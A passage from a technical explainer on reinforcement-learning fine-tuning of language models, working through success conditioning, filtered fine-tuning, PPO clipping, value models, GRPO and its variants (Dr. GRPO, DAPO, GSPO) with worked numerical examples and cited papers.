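Σ π₀(a) [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1] [Q(a) − ρ₀].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of Q. Equality requires the first bracket to be proportional to the second, and success conditioning meets that requirement because π₊(a)/π₀(a) = Q(a)/ρ₀. No other policy at the same distance gains more. The distance itself works out as

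I = [standard deviation of Q / mean of Q]²,

which Russo calls the action-influence. It measures how much the outcome depends on which action the old policy happens to draw. The relative gain, (ρ₊ − ρ₀)/ρ₀, is also equal to I. For a sequence of tokens, the theorem adds up the divergences at the positions that successful responses pass through, and the maximised quantity is a first-order approximation of the gain. The true chance of success still rises at every position, by a relative amount of at least I.

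Russo's example of a weak round is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options with random payoffs. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505, and the old policy picks each half the time. Among the successes, 49.5% come from arm 1 and 50.5% from arm 2, so the new policy picks the arms with those probabilities. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, and the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing arm 2 would give 0.505, so one round closes 1% of the gap.

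The chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much more likely a rare answer can become, but it leaves more room to drop common answers. Under a limit of 1, an answer's probability can rise from one in 10,000 to about 1%, compared with about 16% under a limit of 1 on KL(π ‖ π₀). Russo therefore describes success conditioning as a cautious method that, when it fails, hardly changes the policy rather than damaging it.

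### Why one round is not enough

For a mathematics problem, the same formulas can imply a large update rather than a cautious one. A deterministic verifier gives every complete response a success probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the action-influence over complete responses is (1 − ρ₀)/ρ₀, where ρ₀ is the current pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.3, the action-influence is 2.33 and the new pass rate is 0.3 × (1 + 2.33) = 1. An exact fit would solve every training prompt with a nonzero pass rate in a single round.

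The bandit differs from a multi-step solution because its outcome remains random after the choice. Suppose the two arms are instead two ways of beginning a solution, which lead to a correct answer 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Success conditioning still barely changes the choice between them, but it also removes all the later tokens that led to failure, so both beginnings always end in a correct answer. The network can therefore reach a perfect result with only small changes at early tokens, provided it can learn all the changes at later ones.

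In practice the model cannot learn the answers exactly, and the guaranteed pass rate, e^(−KL), falls quickly with length because the divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.005 per token adds up to 1 over 200 tokens, which lowers the guaranteed pass rate to 37%. Russo gives a similar bound. With deterministic text generation, an excess loss of Δ per response changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2).

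The batch is also only a small sample of the target. On the pencil problem, a model that fit the accepted responses exactly would write responses 1, 4 and 7 word for word, each a third of the time. Its pass rate on that problem would be 1, but it might have learned nothing about arithmetic. If the batch contains no accepted response to a problem, there is no target for that problem. Singh and colleagues obtained at least one correct response for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH questions.

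The theorem covers only prompts in the training set. In the ReST-EM runs, accuracy on the training problems rose roughly linearly with each round, while accuracy on the MATH test improved little after the first. On APPS, test performance fell after the second round, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of problems. They also tried a single larger round, with three times as many responses per problem from the original model. It reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. This fits the theory, because later rounds could add nothing if the first had reached its target. However, the differences are small, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs and measure the variance.

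### Repeating the rounds

Russo left open whether repeated rounds eventually reach the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that they converge to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. For a single choice, the probability of action a after k exact rounds is proportional to π₀(a) Q(a)ᵏ. In Russo's bandit, the ratio of arm 2's probability to arm 1's grows by 2% each round, so it takes 55 rounds to close half of the gap to the best policy and 265 to close 99% of it.

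Brun and Sun show that, for single choices, coming within ε of the best success rate takes at most a multiple of log(1/ε) rounds. That multiple grows without limit as the second-best action approaches the best. For longer decision processes with discounted rewards, the bound is a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. These are worst cases, and Brun and Sun regard slow movement as the downside of stability.

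Their proofs assume a finite table of states, freely adjustable probabilities in each state, and exact knowledge of every action's value. They also assume that every state starts with a positive chance of success. A state with no chance of success has to be excluded, and the policy there never improves, which is the starvation problem again. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens adds another restriction, because a token outside that set can never appear in an accepted response.

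Wang and colleagues, whose algorithm updates the frozen copy every S steps, drop the assumption of an exact fit. They prove three results for bandits in which every action has its own logit:

- For any fixed S, the policy converges to the best action, as long as the learning rate times the largest average reward is below 4.
- The remaining gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of gradient steps. A larger S only lengthens the initial phase.
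- If the best of K actions starts with a small probability x, strict on-policy training needs at least on the order of (1/x)^(K−1) steps. With S of the order of 1/x, about (1/x) log(1/x) steps suffice.

In the last case, stale data make training faster. One of Wang and colleagues' simulations has three actions with average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89 and starting probabilities of 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.8995. The policy gradient on an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. The best action has by far the largest advantage, but it is so rare that the second-best action's logit rises about 16 times as fast. The policy therefore moves towards the second-best action and stays near it for a long time. The reward-weighted target instead multiplies each action's probability by its reward divided by the average reward. In every exact round, the best action's probability therefore grows by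 11% relative to the second-best's, however rare the best action is. After about 65 rounds, the best action would be the most likely.

Much of this may not carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues assume infinitely many samples, a single best action and strictly positive average rewards. A verifier that marks complete responses 0 or 1 violates the last assumption because every wrong response gets 0, and it usually violates the second because several responses can be correct. The trap also needs a second-best action that succeeds fairly often. This can't happen with complete responses if the 0/1 mark is deterministic, but it could happen when the model chooses between two solution strategies. Their algorithm also draws new samples from the frozen copy for each step, so it covers responses from an outdated model but not repeated passes over the same few responses, which risk memorisation.

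### A lower bound and its repair

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe filtered fine-tuning as maximising a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound follows from one inequality. Let u = π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x) be the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when sampled. The pass rate is the average of r·u over responses from the frozen copy, and u is never less than 1 + log u, so

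ρ_θ(x) ≥ ρ₀(x) + E[r(x, y) log u], averaged over y from π₀.

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the negative of the supervised loss. The two sides are equal before the first step and diverge as the model changes. In the three-answer example, at the target, the bound is 0.66 and the true pass rate is 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise calls the supervised objective a stable but loose lower bound.

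Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance weights. They multiply each accepted response's loss by w, the response's probability under a more recent model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If the more recent model is the current one, the weighted gradient is again the policy gradient of the current pass rate. For one prompt with 0/1 rewards, the weights change only the path training takes, since the weighted and unweighted objectives both have their maximum at a pass rate of 1. The weights can change where training ends up when a network cannot fit all prompts at once and training has to favour some of them.

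The weights are hard to use on long responses because they are products over tokens. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the response has a weight of 52. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the method practical by using a separate ratio for each token and keeping it between 0.2 and 1.8. This limits the noise, but the result is no longer the exact policy gradient.

The evidence for the repair is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 5.1% on a 500-problem MATH test with one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, against 8.7% for plain supervised fine-tuning. On responses chosen by rejection sampling, which is closer to filtered fine-tuning, the repair brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 30.3% on five benchmarks, about twice the untrained model's score. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that the repair trained stably but had a lower final result than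 the paper's own method. Both comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a competing method.

### Stale wrong answers

All of this concerns accepted responses. Wrong responses from an earlier model are more dangerous, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show. With a reward of −1 for a wrong response, REINFORCE on a fixed batch maximises

Σ π₀(y|x) log π_θ(y|x) over correct y, minus the same sum over wrong y.

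The first sum is at most zero, but the second has no lower limit because log π_θ goes to minus infinity as a probability goes to zero. The objective can therefore grow without limit by making a single wrong response ever less likely. The inequality behind the lower bound also reverses when multiplied by a negative reward, so for wrong responses the logarithm gives an upper bound on the true objective. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the true objective rises.

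Fresh sampling normally prevents this, because a response that has become unlikely hardly ever appears in a new batch. A fixed batch still contains it as often as it did at the start. The table shows the push on the logit of C, the wrong answer, at the start, when its probability is 0.7, and later, when it has fallen to 0.01 (with A at 0.66 and B at 0.33).

| Training signal | Push on C at 0.7 | Push on C at 0.01 |
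|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only, fixed batch | −0.70 | −0.01 |
| Rewards of 1 and −1, fresh samples | −0.42 | −0.02 |
| Rewards of 1 and −1, fixed batch | −0.42 | −0.70 |
| TOPR, fixed batch | −0.42 | −0.01 |

On the fixed batch with negative rewards, the push against C grows even though C's probability is already close to zero. The damage is limited in this small example, but in a network all responses share parameters, so an endless push against one can make the others worse. Rewards of 0 and 1 don't prevent this once the program subtracts a baseline. With the initial pass rate of 0.3 as the baseline, the fixed batch pushes C's logit by −0.21 at every step, whatever C's current probability. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that in off-policy training, a positive baseline drives the model away from the policy that wrote the data, while a negative one keeps it close.

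Their algorithm, TOPR, multiplies each wrong response's gradient by π_θ/π₀, capped at 1. A wrong response then loses influence as it becomes unlikely, and the objective is bounded. They deliberately keep correct responses at full weight, because the ratio would shrink the gradient of a correct response that is currently unlikely under the model. Wang and colleagues analyse this weakness in on-policy REINFORCE.

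Le Roux and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 16 responses to each GSM8K training problem and a single pass over the data. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the marking program needed to find a result. Training on correct responses alone was stable but ended well below TOPR, so the wrong responses were useful when their weights could shrink.

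Capping the ratio mattered less than including it. Under the default settings, which also limited the size of each gradient, ordinary importance weights without a cap did as well as TOPR. When that limit was loosened a hundredfold and wrong responses made up 60% of the data, TOPR still improved on the starting model, but the uncapped version made it worse and raised the share of unusable responses from 12% to 31%.

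## How PPO and GRPO use correct and incorrect answers

Stale wrong answers do the most damage when a program takes many steps on one batch, which is the situation PPO addresses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They had found that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often changed the policy so much that it stopped working. PPO limits how far the probability of each sampled action, which in a language model is a token, can usefully move before the program collects new samples.

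### The ratio and the clip

For every token in a sampled response, PPO compares the current model with the model that wrote the response:

uₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_old(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The ratio is 1 before the first step. A first attempt at an objective would be the average of uₜAₜ, where Aₜ is the token's advantage. The gradient of this product is uₜAₜ∇log π_θ, so the first step is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Nothing in the product stops later steps from pushing a ratio to 5 or 50, however, so PPO maximises the average of

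min(uₜAₜ, clip(uₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range, and a common choice for ε is 0.2.

If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the token's advantage is +1, training raises its probability until it reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the objective stays at 1.2 and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, training lowers the probability until it reaches 0.4, and below that the objective stays at −0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, for example because an update on another response changed shared parameters.

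| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but one large step can still overshoot it, and the clipped term then has no gradient to bring the probability back.

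In the example with three answers, A and B are correct with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and C is wrong with probability 0.7. With a baseline of 0.3 and small steps on a large fixed batch, PPO stops raising A's probability at 0.24 and B's at 0.12, and stops lowering C's at 0.56. One round therefore raises the pass rate from 0.30 to about 0.44, or to about 0.36 if it uses only the correct answers. Filtered fine-tuning on the same batch moves the pass rate toward 1, because its loss doesn't limit how far the probabilities can change.

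Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with no limit on policy change averaged −0.39, worse than the random policy, while clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and the amount of policy change that is safe might be larger or smaller for a language model.

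### How the value model spreads one reward over many tokens

PPO needs an advantage for each token, but the verifier marks only the finished response. A second network, the value model V, fills the gap. It takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and predicts the final reward, and the training program reduces its squared prediction error. With rewards of 0 and 1, the prediction is an estimated chance of success. Each token changes that estimate by

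δₜ = V(after the token) − V(before it),

where the actual reward takes the place of V after the last token. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual formula, adds later changes with shrinking weights (leaving out the optional discount for delayed rewards):

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Response 3 to the pencil problem multiplied correctly and then added 30 instead of subtracting it. Suppose the value model predicts 0.40 at the start, 0.70 after the multiplication and 0.05 after "84 + 30". Treating each piece of the response as one step gives these advantages:

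| Piece of response 3 | Value before | Value after | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| 84 + 30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| = 114 | 0.05 | 0 (reward) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At λ = 0, the correct multiplication gets a positive advantage and the plus sign gets a negative one. With a perfect value model, this is Russo's token-level advantage, but a poor value model gives positive and negative advantages to the wrong pieces. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each piece gets the final reward minus the prediction before it. That prediction serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the expected gradient. However, every piece gets a negative advantage, including the correct multiplication. Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade off errors from the value model against penalizing correct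 steps.

The value model also takes a lot of memory and compute. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *DeepSeekMath* that it is typically about as large as the policy, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train the value model to predict accurately at every token.

### Two KL penalties

"KL penalty" has two meanings in PPO. In the original paper, it penalizes distance from the previous policy and is an alternative to clipping. The algorithm halves the penalty's coefficient when the policy has moved much less than a target distance and doubles it when the policy has moved much more. This version scored at most 0.74 on the robot tasks, so clipping became the main method.

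In language-model training, the penalty usually measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and it is subtracted from the reward. Each token's reward is reduced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), which on average adds up to β times the KL divergence over a response. With β = 0.04, a response that is 20 times as likely as under the reference model has its total reward reduced by 0.12. Shao and colleagues describe this as the standard protection against over-optimising a learned reward model, which is reliable only on responses like those in its training data.

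Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, and that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation used by the reference model. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The first argument assumes that the rule is right about every response the model might learn to write. A rule that compares final numbers works the same way on any text, but it accepted response 7, in which two mistakes cancelled out, and it would keep accepting similar responses as they became more common.

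### From PPO back to filtered fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning is what remains of PPO after four changes:

1. Set the coefficient of the KL penalty to zero, so that the verifier's mark is the whole reward.
2. Replace the value model's predictions by zero and set λ to 1. Every token in a correct response then has an advantage of 1 and every token in a wrong response has an advantage of 0.
3. Remove the clip.
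4. Replace the ratio uₜ in the objective by its logarithm.

With one gradient step per batch, the first two changes are enough. The ratio uₜ is exactly 1, so the minimum and the clip have no effect, as Shao and colleagues point out, and the update is plain REINFORCE. The last two changes matter from the second step onwards. The gradient of the ratio is uₜ∇log π_θ, and the gradient of its logarithm is ∇log π_θ. PPO therefore gives a correct token more weight as it becomes likelier, then none once the ratio passes the clipping limit, while the supervised loss always gives it a weight of 1. The first two changes also discard information about failures, because a baseline of zero leaves incorrect answers unused.

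### GRPO and the group of eight

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO to get rid of the value model without losing the baseline. GRPO draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean and standard deviation instead:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in response i gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, averages over the tokens in each response, and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

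For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation depends only on the share of correct responses, p̂, and equals √(p̂(1 − p̂)). As Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write out, a correct response then gets an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and a wrong one gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). In groups of eight this gives:

| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Total weight on each side |
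|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 3.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

(A program that computes the standard deviation with a divisor of seven instead of eight gets advantages about 6% smaller.)

A lone success or a lone failure in a group of eight therefore gets a large weight. On the pencil problem, responses 1, 4 and 7 each get +1.29 and the five wrong ones each get −0.77. Response 8, which made a slip in the final subtraction, gets the same penalty as response 6, which was wrong from the start. Without a value model, GRPO cannot distinguish the good tokens in a failed response from the bad ones. Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step, which restores some of the detail but requires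 another network.

When all eight responses to a prompt are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO thus implicitly filters prompts, whereas filtered fine-tuning filters responses. Neither method learns from a prompt with no correct response. When all eight responses are correct, filtered fine-tuning adds them to its data, but GRPO ignores them. If the GRPO loss includes a KL penalty, a group with zero advantages still pulls the model slightly towards the reference model.

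The probability that a group's answers are all correct or all incorrect, leaving no contrast between them, is ρᴳ + (1 − ρ)ᴳ. For groups of eight, this is under 1% at a pass rate of 0.5, but 43% at 0.1 or 0.9 and 92% at 0.01. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to measured solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and obtained 44%. Training on those problems would waste nearly half of the groups, even though every response in them might be useful in itself.

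### GRPO as a contrast between correct and incorrect responses

The two sides of a group always carry equal total weight, and this leads to a simple form of the update. Let s₊ be the average of ∇log π over the correct responses in a group and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. The correct responses make up a share p̂ of the group and each has an advantage of (1 − p̂)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. Together they contribute p̂(1 − p̂)/σ times s₊. Since σ² = p̂(1 − p̂), that factor is just σ. The wrong responses contribute −σ times s₋ by the same calculation, so the first update is

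g = σ(s₊ − s₋).

Bay and Yearick prove this identity for a group of any size. Filtered fine-tuning with equally weighted prompts takes the step s₊. GRPO subtracts the corresponding step for the wrong responses and multiplies the difference by σ, which is largest when half the responses are correct. On average, adding s₊ and subtracting the step for wrong responses move the model's parameters in the same direction, as the argument about rewards of 1 and −1 showed, but their noise differs in a single batch. The subtraction also cancels the part of the update that comes from features common to correct and wrong responses, such as an opening phrase, which s₊ alone would reinforce.

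Li and colleagues derive a version that includes the clip. In their form, GRPO maximises σ times the gap between the average clipped ratio of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. One can also write the gap as an average over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response, 15 pairs in the pencil problem. (In a group of two there is only one pair, with advantages of +1 and −1, which brings GRPO close to DPO.)

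Li and colleagues object that GRPO still scores each response without reference to the others' content. They propose adding the wrong responses to the prompt when computing a correct response's probability, and adding the correct responses when computing a wrong one's. This raised scores by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points on four mathematics tests with two small models. It also creates the reverse of the mismatch caused by STaR's hints, because the model writes the response without the extra text but trains with it. The probability ratio then differs from 1 even before the first step, so the update is no longer a policy gradient of the pass rate on the original prompt.

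### One formula for all the methods

Shao and colleagues place these methods in one scheme. Each method takes responses from somewhere, scores them and adds up the gradients of their token log-probabilities, each multiplied by a weight they call the gradient coefficient. Their table, in slightly simplified form, is:

| Method | Source of the responses | Reward | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
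| Supervised fine-tuning | fixed dataset | none (human selection) | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | model before training | rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Filtered fine-tuning, fresh samples | current model | rule | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| DPO | model before training, in pairs | rule | positive for the correct response, negative for the wrong one |
| PPO | current model | reward model | Aₜ |
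| GRPO | current model, in groups | reward model | Aᵢ + β(π_ref/π_θ − 1) |

The extra term for GRPO comes from the KL penalty in the loss. When the current model gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does, the term is negative but never below −β. With β = 0.04, the value used in the GRPO paper's experiments, this is small compared with advantages around 1. The term becomes positive and much larger when the current model gives a token a far lower probability than the reference model does.

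The reward column lists the rewards Shao and colleagues used, but the methods don't require those rewards. A learned reward model scored 64 responses per question, so the advantages in their runs were not limited to two values per group, unlike those in the table for groups of eight. They took only one gradient step after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip that GRPO inherits from PPO had no effect in the runs that introduced GRPO. Their table covers only this first step and would need another column to show what happens when a program reuses the batch.

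Shao and colleagues also note that all these algorithms "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function". If that function marks an answer incorrectly, the sign or size of the coefficient changes, and nothing in the formulas can detect the error.

### Which function of the pass rate each method climbs

Davis and Recht compare the methods by their objectives. With rewards of 0 and 1, each method's average update is the gradient of an increasing function h of the pass rate ρ, averaged over prompts. For REINFORCE, h is ρ itself. For filtered fine-tuning with equally weighted prompts, h is nearly log ρ, and for GRPO it is nearly 2 arcsin √ρ.

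The contrast form gives the GRPO result in a few steps. By the identity between filtering and the policy gradient, s₊ is ∇ρ/ρ on average. Applied to the wrong responses, whose total probability is 1 − ρ, the same identity makes the average of s₋ equal to −∇ρ/(1 − ρ). The difference is ∇ρ/[ρ(1 − ρ)]. In a large group σ is close to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), and multiplying by it leaves

∇ρ / √(ρ(1 − ρ)) = ∇(2 arcsin √ρ).

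The derivative of h multiplies each prompt's ∇ρ, so it determines how much weight a prompt gets at each level of difficulty. The rows for eight responses below come from the exact formulas for finite groups.

| Method | Function h(ρ) | Multiplier at ρ = 0.1 | at ρ = 0.5 | at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | ρ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Filtering, many responses | log ρ | 10.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
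| Filtering, eight responses | near log ρ | 5.70 | 1.99 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, many responses | 2 arcsin √ρ | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| GRPO, eight responses | near 2 arcsin √ρ | 2.33 | 1.86 | 2.33 |

Filtering favours hard prompts, while GRPO favours hard and easy prompts equally over those of medium difficulty. Raising a pass rate from 0.1 to 0.2, or from 0.8 to 0.9, adds 0.28 to the arcsine function, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.20. The size of the effects in the table depends on the group size. In a group of eight, the GRPO multiplier never exceeds √7, or 2.65, even for a prompt that the model almost never solves. The formula for large groups would give 10 at a pass rate of 0.01, and more at lower pass rates.

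Bay and Yearick turn this shortfall into a rule for choosing group sizes. To reach 95% of the large-group gradient, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11 responses and one with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69. With eight responses, the prompt with the lower pass rate gets only 54% of that gradient. The rule is useful for planning only if the developer wants to optimize the large-group objective, because using a smaller group slightly changes the objective being optimized.

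*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) treats the same effect as an error. It shows that once a program has dropped groups with identical marks, the advantages of correct responses are too low on hard prompts and too high on very easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. For example, at a pass rate of 0.1, the ideal standardised advantage of a correct response is 3, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65. However, the bias exists only among the groups that remain. If the dropped groups are counted as zeros and the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the average update points exactly along ∇ρ.

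Other weights produce other objectives. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives nearly the log-odds, log[ρ/(1 − ρ)]. For large groups, the multipliers in the columns of the table are then 11.1, 4 and 11.1. Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves GRPO towards the plain pass rate. Davis and Recht also give a recipe for weights whose objective approaches any chosen smooth function h as the group grows.

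Davis and Recht don't recommend any of these functions, and they have doubts about both the logarithm and the arcsine. They compare the dispute between GRPO and REINFORCE to the one between two standard classifier losses, neither of which is best for every task. Their result shows that the choice of advantage, which much of the literature presents as a way to reduce noise, also determines which prompts training emphasizes most.

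### Dr. GRPO removes two divisions

Liu and colleagues regard two of GRPO's divisions as biases, and their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), deletes both.

The first is the division by response length, which favours short correct responses in GRPO as it does in filtered fine-tuning. It also favours long wrong responses, because the penalty on each token shrinks as the response grows. At the same advantage, each token in a 400-token wrong response gets a quarter of the penalty on each token in a 100-token one. This may partly explain why responses grew longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found self-correcting phrases in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which that training began, so not all of the self-correction came from reinforcement learning.

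*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that supervised training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. This fits the claim that incorrect responses cause the lengthening, but it does not isolate the effect of the division. The problem extends beyond GRPO, since Liu and colleagues found the same division in all the popular open-source PPO programs they examined, even though PPO's formula does not contain it.

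The second is the division by the standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias because it raises the weight of very easy and very hard questions. This is consistent with the contrast form, where an evenly split group has the largest update, because the division narrows the relative gap between groups without reversing it. Without the division, the update is σ²(s₊ − s₋), so a group with one correct response in eight has a factor of 0.11 and an evenly split one has 0.25. With the division, the factors are 0.33 and 0.50.

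Whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a bias depends on the objective. Apart from the clip, Dr. GRPO is REINFORCE with a group baseline, so its objective is the plain pass rate. GRPO's extra weights are errors under that objective but correct if the objective is the arcsine function. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled. But each simulated prompt had its own adjustable probability and shared no parameters with the others, so the simulation cannot show whether the extra weight on hard problems reduces a real network's accuracy on other problems.

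### DAPO makes rare tokens easier to raise and replaces silent groups

*DAPO* started with a GRPO run that scored only 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 47% for DeepSeek's run with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its responses lost variety early in training, and some groups contained nearly identical responses. DAPO drops the KL penalty and makes four other changes.

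DAPO raises the upper clip limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 stops at 0.012. If every batch raised the rare token's probability to the limit, reaching 0.5 would take 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one. Keeping the lower limit at 0.8 prevents training from pushing token probabilities to zero too quickly.

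DAPO's second change is dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so with randomly drawn prompts, replacing them makes the update larger without changing its average direction. At the 44% of groups discarded for Big-Math, the update grows by a factor of about 1.8. The benefit is a steadier gradient, because each batch contains the same number of informative prompts even late in training, when many prompts have become easy. Generating the extra responses takes more computation, although *DAPO* argues that the longest responses usually determine the waiting time anyway.

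The third change divides by the total length of the group's responses instead of each response's own length, so all tokens in a group count equally. This removes the preference for long failures within a group. As written, though, the formula still has a larger divisor for a prompt with long responses than for one with short responses, which Dr. GRPO avoids.

The last change concerns responses that the program cuts off at the maximum length. Marking them wrong punishes sound reasoning that merely ran out of space. DAPO first left such responses out of the loss and then introduced a graded penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. With this penalty the reward is no longer simply 0 or 1, so the functions of the pass rate describe DAPO only approximately. (Its use of −1 for wrong answers makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation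 gives the same advantages for either scale.)

Together the changes raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. The largest rise, from 42% to 50%, came when the team added the last change, dynamic sampling. Because the changes were cumulative, dynamic sampling might add more or less than eight points on its own. The size of the gain is also uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

### GSPO clips whole responses

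GRPO's clip works on tokens although the reward belongs to the response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame this mismatch for the sudden collapse of large training runs. Each token ratio rests on a single sampled token, and they argue that the resulting noise builds up over long responses. Their method, GSPO, gives the whole response one ratio:

s = [π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens.

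This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips it at about 0.9997 and 1.0004, which are much closer to 1 than 0.8 and 1.2 are, but a response of 1,000 tokens can still become 49% more likely before its mean ratio reaches 1.0004. Once a response crosses the limit in the direction of its advantage, GSPO drops all its tokens from the update. GSPO excludes about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet Zheng and colleagues report that it improves the model more with the same amount of computation.

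GSPO matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one update changed about 10% of the sub-networks that processed the same response. This made individual token ratios jump, and GRPO trained properly only if the program recorded which sub-networks the old model had used and forced the new model to use them again. GSPO did not need this step because the probability of the whole response changed far less. The Qwen team used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn tasks in sequence, uses it for every stage of training.

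The theoretical argument for GSPO is weaker than its results. An exact correction for outdated samples would use the full ratio without the exponent 1/T. For the response whose 200 tokens have each become 2% more likely, GSPO's ratio is 1.02, while the exact weight is 52. GSPO also keeps both of the divisions that Dr. GRPO removes, by length and by standard deviation, so there is no single agreed correction to GRPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the ratio on the same type of Qwen3 model by keeping GSPO's clip and training with and without the ratio as a weight. Both runs left out the division by the standard deviation. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO works because it stops training on responses whose probabilities have changed too much, not because it reweights the rest.

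## How DPO uses pairs of answers

GRPO compares all the responses in a group, while DPO compares responses two at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a way to train on human preferences. The usual procedure was to train a reward model on people's choices between two responses, then run PPO against it. DPO replaces both stages with one supervised loss on the pairs and doesn't require sampling from the model during training.

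### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

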